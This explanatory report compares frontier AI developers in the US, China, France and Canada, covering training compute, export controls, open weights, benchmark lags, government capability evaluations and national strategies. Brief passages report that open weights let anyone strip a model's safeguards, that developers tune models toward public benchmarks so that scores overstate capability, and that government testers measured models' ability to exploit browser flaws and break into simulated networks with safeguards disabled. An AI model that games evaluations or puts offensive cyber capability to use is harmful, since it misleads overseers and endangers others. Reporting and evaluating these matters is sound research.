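# Competition among frontier AI developers in the United States, China, France and Canada

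## The four countries, their developers and what they need to build a model

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the large AI models behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. France has one notable developer, Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, and Canada has one, Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019. All four governments see these companies as important to national power, but they support them with very different amounts of money and computing equipment.

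US export controls and the publication of finished models shape this competition more than anything else. Export controls require a licence to send listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. Since October 2022 the US government has used them to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. Many developers, above all Chinese ones, publish their finished models so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Export controls can stop a shipment of chips, but they do much less to restrict a model that is already on the internet. How developers build a model explains why the chips matter so much and what a developer gives away by publishing one.

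### How developers make a model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. The computation is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are called the model's weights, or parameters. The weights are random at first, so the output is too.

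In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text (web pages, books, computer code) through the model and checks, at each position, what probability the model gave to the token that came next. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a model that gave the right token a 50% chance has an error of 0.69, and one that gave it a 1% chance has an error of 4.6. An algorithm then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights a little accordingly. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, because these help to predict text.

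A pre-trained model is good at continuing a document but not much use as an assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training makes it useful as an assistant. The developer first trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the better-graded behaviour more likely.

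This second stage can change a model a great deal without adding any weights. Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and followed it in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes as a post-trained version of the same 3-trillion-weight model. The score rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of jobs done by typing commands into a computer, but only from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and from 23% to 25% on a physics test. This is roughly what one would expect if pre-training supplies most of the knowledge and post-training mainly improves its use over many steps. There is some doubt about the size of the Terminal-Bench gain, since a chart that Mistral published a few days later has the old Kimi K3 at 21% on the same test, presumably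 because the software around the model differed. Mistral reported a smaller gain for its own Mistral Large 4, which went from 28% to 41% after three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

Once training ends, the weights stop changing. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next. Customers usually pay by the token, and Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A developer pays for a training run once, but its inference bill grows with every user. More inference can also improve answers, since a model tends to do better on hard problems when it generates a long stretch of working before it replies. Mistral Large 4 has three settings for this. A shortage of chips therefore limits how large a model a firm can train, how many people it can serve,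 and how well it can serve them.

### What the weights are worth

The developer ends up with a file of numbers. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion, which fill two terabytes at 16 bits each. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) notes that Mistral also offers a compressed version for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At 4 bits per number, that version takes up about half a terabyte. Both versions fit on a portable disk but are too large for the memory of any single AI chip now on sale, so running the model takes several expensive chips wired together.

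An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, though the licence may still limit their use. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, train it further or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. A closed model is available only through its developer's products or interface. Open source goes further than open weights and would include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

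The number of weights is a poor guide to a model's quality, and even to how much computation it needs. Most current models are mixtures of experts, in which the weights form many separate blocks and a small routing component picks a few blocks for each token. Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion of its trillion weights on any one token, and Command A+ uses 25 billion of its 218 billion (Cohere, 2026). All the weights still have to sit in memory, but the arithmetic per token falls about twentyfold in Mistral's case. Smaller models can also outperform larger ones. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, released a model with 552 billion weights in September and said that it beat the far larger Kimi K3 on several coding and security tests, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). DeepSeek has an interest in praising its own model, but the chart from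 Mistral, which competes with both developers, also puts a later update of that model ahead of Kimi K3, by 31% to 21% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### What is scarce

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and people also use the word for the chips that supply it. The unit is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb puts pre-training compute at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights active per token and D is the number of training tokens. Of the six operations per weight for each token, two go into making the prediction and four into working out the corrections.

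D has been growing fast. In open-weight models, the ratio of training tokens to active weights has risen 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. By August 2025, recent models used about 400 tokens per weight, some 20 times the optimum of about 20 found by the 2022 "Chinchilla" study. Developers have good reason to exceed that optimum, which gives the best model for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running it. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

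KIberblick reports that Mistral trained Mistral Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Mistral has not published a token count, but assuming 400 tokens for each of the model's 49 billion active weights, it would be about 20 trillion. The formula then gives 6 × 49 billion × 20 trillion, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible figure for recent hardware, the run would take roughly 18 days.

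The eighteen days don't include the failed runs, the many small experiments that settle the design, the reinforcement learning or serving customers, all of which compete for the same chips. A rival with 100,000 chips could in principle do the same calculation in under a day, but in practice it trains a bigger model or tests many more ideas before committing to one. Much of the advantage of having more compute comes from this, and it is hard to see from outside because companies announce the final model but seldom the experiments behind it.

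Data is scarce in a different way, because the web has plenty of text but only a limited amount of it is good. Every developer can collect roughly the same pages, so developers gain an advantage from data that others lack, such as licensed archives, answers written by paid experts, realistic practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and text generated by other models. Training on the outputs of a stronger model is called distillation, and it has led to disputes.

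Skilled people are scarce partly because compute is scarce. People learn to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, and to notice early when a training run is going wrong, mostly by doing the work, and few employers have the equipment. Much of this knowledge is never published, so it spreads when staff change employers.

Developers can buy the other three, up to a point. DeepSeek's second funding round had raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion) by early November, according to foreign press reports cited in *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*, TMTPost's profile of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng. But American suppliers cannot lawfully ship chips to a Chinese firm without any required licence, however much the firm can pay.

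The US government can impose such a limit because of how the industry makes chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no chip factories. Some large buyers also design their own, including Google, which has a long-running series, Huawei, which leads in China, and Amazon. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon runs the fast version of its Ergo model on in-house chips at 2,200 tokens a second. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the leading designs from outside China. It relies on ASML, in the Netherlands, the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon wafers. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Producing each token means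 reading billions of weights from memory, so without HBM a fast processor would be idle most of the time. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make almost all of it. Washington has direct authority over Nvidia and Micron, and considerable leverage over the foreign suppliers because their factories and machines contain American technology. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports. China has domestic firms at each of these steps, but all are behind the leaders. France and Canada have no leading firm at any of them.

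### The developers in December 2026

The table lists each company's latest main general-purpose model.

| Country | Developer | Latest main model (2026) | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | No |
| | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | No |
| | Google | Gemini 4 (October) | No, though its smaller Gemma models are |
| | Meta | Muse Wonder (by October) | No, though Muse Spark Open is |
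| | xAI | Grok 4.8 (still unreleased on 10 November) | No |
| | Amazon | Ergo (1 December) | Yes |
| China | DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash-1017 (17 October) | Yes |
| | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (23 October) | Yes, since 4 November |
| | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max (November) | No, though many earlier Qwen models are |
| | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (August) | Yes |
| France | Mistral | Mistral Large 4 (6 October) | Yes, since 29 October, with limits on selling it as a hosted service |
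| Canada | Cohere | Command A+ (20 May) | Yes |

A list like this goes out of date within weeks. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro the highest of any open-weight model on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The gap between the two was a matter of months. When Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on 1 December, its open-weight comparisons included Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, Mistral Large 4 and Muse Spark Open, which suggests that these were still current. The release list in DeepSeek's documentation (DeepSeek, 2025) had no newer model by mid-November. Bloomberg reported in November that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max. Alibaba did not release the model's weights. Cohere's entry is the oldest. The newer products it has announced, Embed 5 and Rerank 5, help software search and sort documents and do not write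 text.

As the right-hand column shows, developers in the same country differ on whether they publish their models. Five of the six American companies keep their main model closed. The exception, Amazon, earns money from renting out computers whichever model runs on them. Three of the four Chinese companies publish theirs, but Alibaba, long one of the most open developers, held back its newest. The list omits some capable developers, including Xiaomi in China, whose MiMo models compete with DeepSeek's, and Nvidia, which publishes its own Nemotron models.

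The United States and China belong in this comparison because together they hold most of the world's AI compute. France and Canada are included because they are rich, middle-sized powers that cannot match American or Chinese spending, and each has chosen to back one national company that trains its own general models. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the training data, according to Mozilla's chief technology officer. Unlike a company, though, such a consortium does not have to depend on revenue from customers. Aleph Alpha, Germany's nearest equivalent to Mistral, signed a merger agreement with Cohere in September 2026 that still needed regulators' approval, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026). The merged company is to have headquarters in both Berlin and Toronto,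 so it is a little harder to say which country's national developer it will be.

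## What "frontier" means and how far apart the countries are

The frontier is the highest general capability that any publicly available model has reached at a given date, and a frontier model is one at or near that level. A model can therefore fall off the frontier without changing, because newer models surpass it. When Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Anthropic and OpenAI then released new models in November. By early December the best closed models led Kimi by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Kimi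 was a frontier model in October by almost any definition. Whether it still is depends on how close to the highest level a model must be, and there is no agreed threshold.

Requiring models to be "publicly available" also affects when the frontier is considered to have advanced. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates that it was about as capable as Claude Fable 5, which went on general sale on 9 June. If public availability is required, the frontier reached that level in June, although the capability had existed for at least two months.

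People often use market share, price or training compute as a stand-in for capability, and each can mislead:

- **Market share.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, examined Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model up to then, and it beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on seven of eight tests. Yet a month after release it had less than 5% of the downloads that gpt-oss had at the same age.
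- **Price.** In September 2025 CAISI found that one American model matched DeepSeek's best for 35% less money on average. By May 2026 the order had mostly reversed, and CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, its nearest American equivalent, on five of seven tests. DeepSeek was behind the frontier on both occasions.
- **Compute.** Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored slightly higher on Epoch's capability scale (150 against 147). DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4 five months later with less than a hundredth of its compute. Epoch labels the two American estimates speculative, but the first would have to be more than seven times too high, relative to the second, to change their order.

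### Calculating a lag

A lag expresses a difference in capability as the time between a leading model reaching a score and a follower reaching the same score. Raschka calculates it on the Progress Index, a second Artificial Analysis scale. This index is better than the Intelligence Index for comparing models years apart, because the Intelligence Index's tests change from version to version. For each open-weight model, Raschka looks back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded the open-weight model's score.

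| Model | Score | Closed model that first reached it | Lag when weights came out | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 368 | (leads the index) | | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5, on 9 June | 175 days | 177 days |

Fable 5.1 appeared on 1 September, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the best one available was then 93 days behind. EconoTimes mistook the 93 days for the time Kimi needed to catch up with Fable 5.1, which was 64 days, or arguably 52, since Moonshot's customers could use the model from 23 October. The November date is right for comparing open with closed models, because Kimi was in practice a closed model until then. The October date makes more sense for comparing China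 with the United States.

Estimates of the lag are somewhat uncertain because new models raise scores in jumps. A follower's score usually falls between those of two successive leaders, so the lag can be measured from the release of either one. Raschka's rule uses the later, better model, which gives the shortest defensible figure. Using the earlier model gives the longest, and scaling01 reports both.

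These lags all measure past gaps, so an open-weight model won't necessarily reach Fable 5.2's 368 within 93 days. In July scaling01 fitted trend lines to Chinese and American scores and found China 6 months behind when looking back, but projected that a Chinese model would take 11 months from the release of Mythos Preview to match it. That projection depends on the trends continuing.

### Epoch AI's estimates

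Epoch AI measures lags on its own scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. It borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, each model gets a capability C, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. A steep slope (a) means the benchmark separates models of similar ability well. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the scores. The models need not all have taken the same tests, and nobody has to choose how much each test counts. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

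In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It counted an open model as having caught up when the difference in scores was not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, counted as matching GPT-4, with 126.

The second estimate, in May 2026, was an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It redrew its benchmark data at random many times, recalculated the scores, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws. This test is generous to open models, and Epoch AI reports that the average would rise to six months if the open model's best estimate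 had to be strictly higher. The change from three months to four is weak evidence of a widening gap, since the method also changed and four lies well inside the earlier interval.

The gap between the United States and China is longer. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

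The open-closed gap and the China-US gap are different, though commentators often treat them as one because most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September. The open-closed gap had therefore closed for a few weeks on Epoch's measure, while China was still at least four months behind. Today Kimi K3.1 Pro determines both gaps on the Progress Index, but Ergo shows that American open-weight models lag by about three months more. A strong closed model from China, which Alibaba's Qwen4-Max may prove to be, would narrow the China-US gap without changing the open-closed gap.

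### Why the measures disagree

A 2026 study of 17 benchmarks produced a result less favorable to open models than Epoch's. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5% of the score, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed each one, for a total of about 110 measurements. The current gap was 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions are not openly published.

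The most likely explanation is that developers prepare their models for public tests, whether or not they mean to. Questions and answers spread across the web, and some end up in the training data. Developers can also train on tasks built to closely resemble a well-known benchmark. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do more of this and that its own figures understate the gap as a result. But private tests have problems too. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose installations sometimes perform slightly worse than the developer's. OpenAI has also had access to parts of one of the private mathematics benchmarks, which could inflate the scores of its closed models. These problems may explain some of the difference between the estimates of 4 to 6 months and 8 to 10 months.

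The choice of index matters about as much. For Kimi K3, the July model, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Raschka puts it at about three months (95 days) on the Progress Index. Coding and agent tasks, which Kimi does best, make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. The ECI estimate included hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. That estimate (155.5 points, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2) was also preliminary and based on a handful of tests.

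A lag can disappear when a developer chooses which tests to report. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Two thirds of the results were from vision or agent tests, and none covered cybersecurity or very long documents. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the newer K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). By contrast, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) argues that any single average conceals differences like these. Lambert judged in February that the gap was holding at about six months, and he expected open models to stay closest in coding.

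The 17-benchmark study and Raschka's list both put DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that caused a fall in technology shares in January 2025, about four months behind. The study gives 4.3 months between OpenAI's o1-preview and R1, and the list gives 130 days, which is the same interval. They disagree about what followed. In the study, the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. Raschka's list shows a shorter lag for Kimi K3, at 95 days, as it does for the earlier Llama 3.1 405B, at 71. R1's four months is less than the 8 to 10 months that private tests now show, but more than Kimi's two or three months on the Progress Index.

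Cloutier, Kan and colleagues give a third answer in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026). They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), choose four benchmarks typical of each, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. R1 started the reasoning era only 12 points behind o1-preview, compared with 36 points for the first serious open model of the previous era. But no open model fully matched o1-preview until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release.

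Cloutier and colleagues also find that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each era. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, their starting point for agents, in 4.8 months. But this pattern rests on three cases and on their choice of starting points. For example, open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on their tests. They also report that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their tests, although their staff still preferred Fable for daily work.

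All of these lags are measured from release dates, although a developer may finish a model months before releasing it. The lag between training dates is the release lag plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, then 114 days passed before it released Fable 5. Safety testing accounts for some of this time. If a follower releases its models sooner after training than the leader does, the lag in know-how is longer than the lag between releases.

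Unreleased models are another reason to treat every lag given here as a lower estimate of the gap between the developers' best internal models. If a leading company reached 337 on the Progress Index with an internal model before 1 September, Kimi's true lag is longer than 93 days, and the best internal model may be well above 368. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, but the American leaders probably hold back more because they have both commercial and safety reasons to do so.

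At least one bias works in the other direction, because open-weight models often wait longer for independent testing. In October 2025, Epoch AI thought the measured gap looked too large because several new open models did not yet have enough results for a score.

### Tests by the US government

CAISI's evaluations avoid some of these problems. It downloads the weights of Chinese models and runs them on servers it controls, so it can use secret questions without sending them to the developer. It chooses the tests in advance and gives all models the same software and comparable token budgets. But CAISI isn't a neutral party, and when it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates". The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that the best American model solved over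 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, is more informative because it includes an estimated lag. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, and two of the benchmarks were not public.

| Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
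| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |

CAISI combined the results using a simpler version of the ECI's method, in which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 times higher, so it should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, and so about eight months behind. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro appeared to match systems only two months old.

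This fits the idea that public tests make trailing developers look closer to the frontier than they are, but the table doesn't prove it. The hacking puzzles are public, and V4 Pro did badly on them too. Every model scores 90% or more on the mathematics and science tests, so there is little room for a gap. The two private tests are also hard, so V4 Pro may have done badly on them because of their difficulty rather than their secrecy.

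Later Chinese models did somewhat better. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity it matched Opus 4.6, which was about four months older, but on PortBench it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8. Small choices in the set-up also affected the results. A special prompt from Z.ai raised the mathematics scores by 5 to 10%.

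CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 only on hacking. One benchmark asked the model to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser into working attacks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full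 ability, and they called the results preliminary because they ran few tests.

Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have closed much of this gap. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models level on three new simulated networks. Anthropic's model dates from June and Kimi's weights came out in November, which suggests a lag of roughly five months. That is within the range of four to seven months that UK AISI had estimated in July for open-weight models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

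### Where Mistral and Cohere stand

The Mistral models on the ECI are older ones. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Mistral Medium 3, a closed model from May 2025, scores 134.2. OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 134.6 on 12 September 2024, so by Raschka's rule Mistral was 237 days, or nearly eight months, behind the frontier. DeepSeek's March 2025 update to V3 scored two points higher than Mistral Medium 3.

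None of these measures shows how far behind Mistral Large 4, Mistral's current model, is. The best available comparison is Mistral's own Terminal-Bench chart, where Large 4 scored 41% and beat Kimi K3. Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, which would place Large 4 between two Kimi models released three months apart. This is a single coding test that each company ran with its own set-up, so it is weak evidence of general capability.

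There is even less evidence about Cohere's Command A+. Raschka doesn't discuss it, scaling01 compares only American and Chinese developers, and CAISI has instructions to test Chinese models. Its distance from the frontier on these scales is therefore unknown.

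## National strategies of the United States and China

A national AI strategy consists of a government's aims for AI and the instruments it uses to pursue them, such as money, law, land, purchasing and diplomacy. Governments sometimes announce aims without creating the instruments to achieve them. In 2025 the White House proposed a financial market that would let start-ups buy computing power without signing long contracts, but a year later the government had not created one, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Policies that are not specific to AI can also matter. A US tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the whole cost of new servers in the year they buy them, which probably helps the builders of data centres more than most federal AI programmes do.

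### Declared goals

On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, President Trump signed an order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The two-page order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has little detail. It required officials to find and undo anything done under President Biden's 2023 AI order that hindered this policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

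*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), written by three of Trump's advisers and published in July, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. An ecosystem includes chips, data centres, models, applications and foreign customers, so a country could lead without having the best model, though the plan aims for the best models too. Its recommendations fall under three headings: faster innovation at home, more infrastructure, and diplomacy, which includes both exports and export controls.

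In 2017, China's State Council, its cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030, when the core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, regards China's newer policies as a continuation of that plan. The most important of these is "AI Plus", which the cabinet set out in August 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (State Council, 2025). It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and aims for an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" by 2035. In March 2026 the national legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, the main guide to Chinese policy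 until 2030, which promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields (MIT FutureTech, *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI*, 2026).

Both governments want to lead the world in AI. Chinese planners attach dates and percentages to their goals, and local officials then have to show progress towards them. The American plan has no numerical targets for the use of AI, the capability of models or the amount of computing power, so it can only be checked recommendation by recommendation. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, checked 103 recommendations and found that by 27 August 2026 the government had completed a public output for seven, partly carried out 54 and begun nine. It could not verify the other 33 from public records. The completed outputs were often just documents or calls for proposals.

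### Who pays

American companies pay for nearly all of the AI build-out in the United States. China's total spending is smaller, but its government pays for a much larger share of it. The figures below are of quite different kinds.

| Spending | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, 2025 | about $295 billion | Actual capital spending, for all purposes |
| The same three companies, 2026 | $490–520 billion | Company forecasts from early February 2026 |
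| US federal grid, laboratory and retraining programmes | about $2.3 billion | Announced funding, only partly for AI |
| All AI investment in China, 2025 | 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion) | Bank of America forecast from mid-2025 |
| Government share of that Chinese total | about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) | Same forecast |
| Alibaba, three years from 2025 | at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) | Company pledge, for cloud and AI |
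| China's third national chip fund, 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Registered capital |
| China's national AI industry fund, 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | Registered capital |

The first row is the most reliable because it comes from company accounts, though it includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres outside the United States. Even so, three American companies spent about three times as much in 2025 as Bank of America expected all of China to spend. The gap in computing power could be narrower than the gap in spending because buildings and electricity are cheaper in China, or wider because Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best chips and often pay more for a given amount of computing power. The 2026 forecasts are less certain, since companies revise them every quarter.

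Politicians often quote investment commitments, which are a weaker kind of figure because they may cover many years, depend on loans not yet arranged, or include projects companies had already planned. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House credits the president with "historic private-sector investment commitments". In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced that their Stargate venture intended to spend $500 billion over four years, but that total gives little indication of how much they spent in any one year.

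Developers without a profitable parent company rely on investors. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI's target was about twice what DeepSeek had raised in its second funding round by early November. This dependence makes the American strategy vulnerable, because construction slows if investors lose confidence, and the White House can do little about that.

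The federal total in the table is the sum of three programmes in the Wilson Center's audit: $1.9 billion for power lines, $380 million for automated laboratories and about $50 million for retraining. It excludes defence, the tax relief on servers and the $39 billion that Congress set aside in 2022 for chip factories, so the full public contribution is much larger, though still small compared with the companies' own spending.

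Chinese state money is harder to count. A typical state fund combines money from the finance ministry, state banks, state-owned companies and local governments, and its managers buy stakes in promising firms. A fund's registered capital is the amount its partners have promised, which they may pay in over several years. Adding the funds together also counts some money twice, because the third chip fund invests in the AI fund. In March 2025 officials announced a further venture fund that they expected to attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, partly from private investors.

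Local governments also subsidise computing directly. Many cities issue vouchers that cover part of a company's bill for renting computing power from an approved data centre. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of these in July 2025. That would matter to a start-up, but it is about a six-hundredth of Alibaba's three-year pledge. Nobody publishes a reliable national total, and cities may well pay out less than they announce because they compete to announce large schemes.

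### Energy and data centres

Electricity is the one input in which China has a clear lead. It generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, compared with about 4,400 in the United States. The International Energy Agency estimated that American data centres used 45% of the electricity consumed by data centres worldwide that year, and Chinese ones 25%. That was roughly 4% of all American electricity and 1% of China's. China also added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, nearly nine times the 49 added in the United States. More than four fifths of the Chinese addition was wind and solar, which produce well below their maximum most of the time, so the ratio overstates the difference in usable power.

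Trump's advisers concede in the action plan that the country's energy capacity has barely grown since the 1970s, while China has expanded its grid quickly. They recommend keeping old power stations open, connecting new ones faster, exempting data centres from some environmental reviews and offering federal land. The Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites by April 2025 and later chose four for a first round. Regulators ordered all six regional grid operators they oversee to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres. Companies have since built a great deal, but by late August 2026 the Wilson Center could not find a completed data centre, a delivered megawatt or a shorter waiting time that it could attribute to the plan.

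Local opposition may prove as serious an obstacle as the grid. Trump promised that technology companies would make "massive contributions" to the places where they build (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), but he could not require them to do so.

China's central planners have more say over where data centres go. Under a programme that began in 2022, they steer new ones towards eight hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap land and power. The 15th Five-Year Plan has a separate chapter on computing power, according to the consultancy Kreab (2026). The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. With these discounts, China is in effect using its surplus of power to make up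 for its shortage of good chips, since one of the main disadvantages of Chinese chips is that they need more electricity for the same amount of computation.

### Adoption at home

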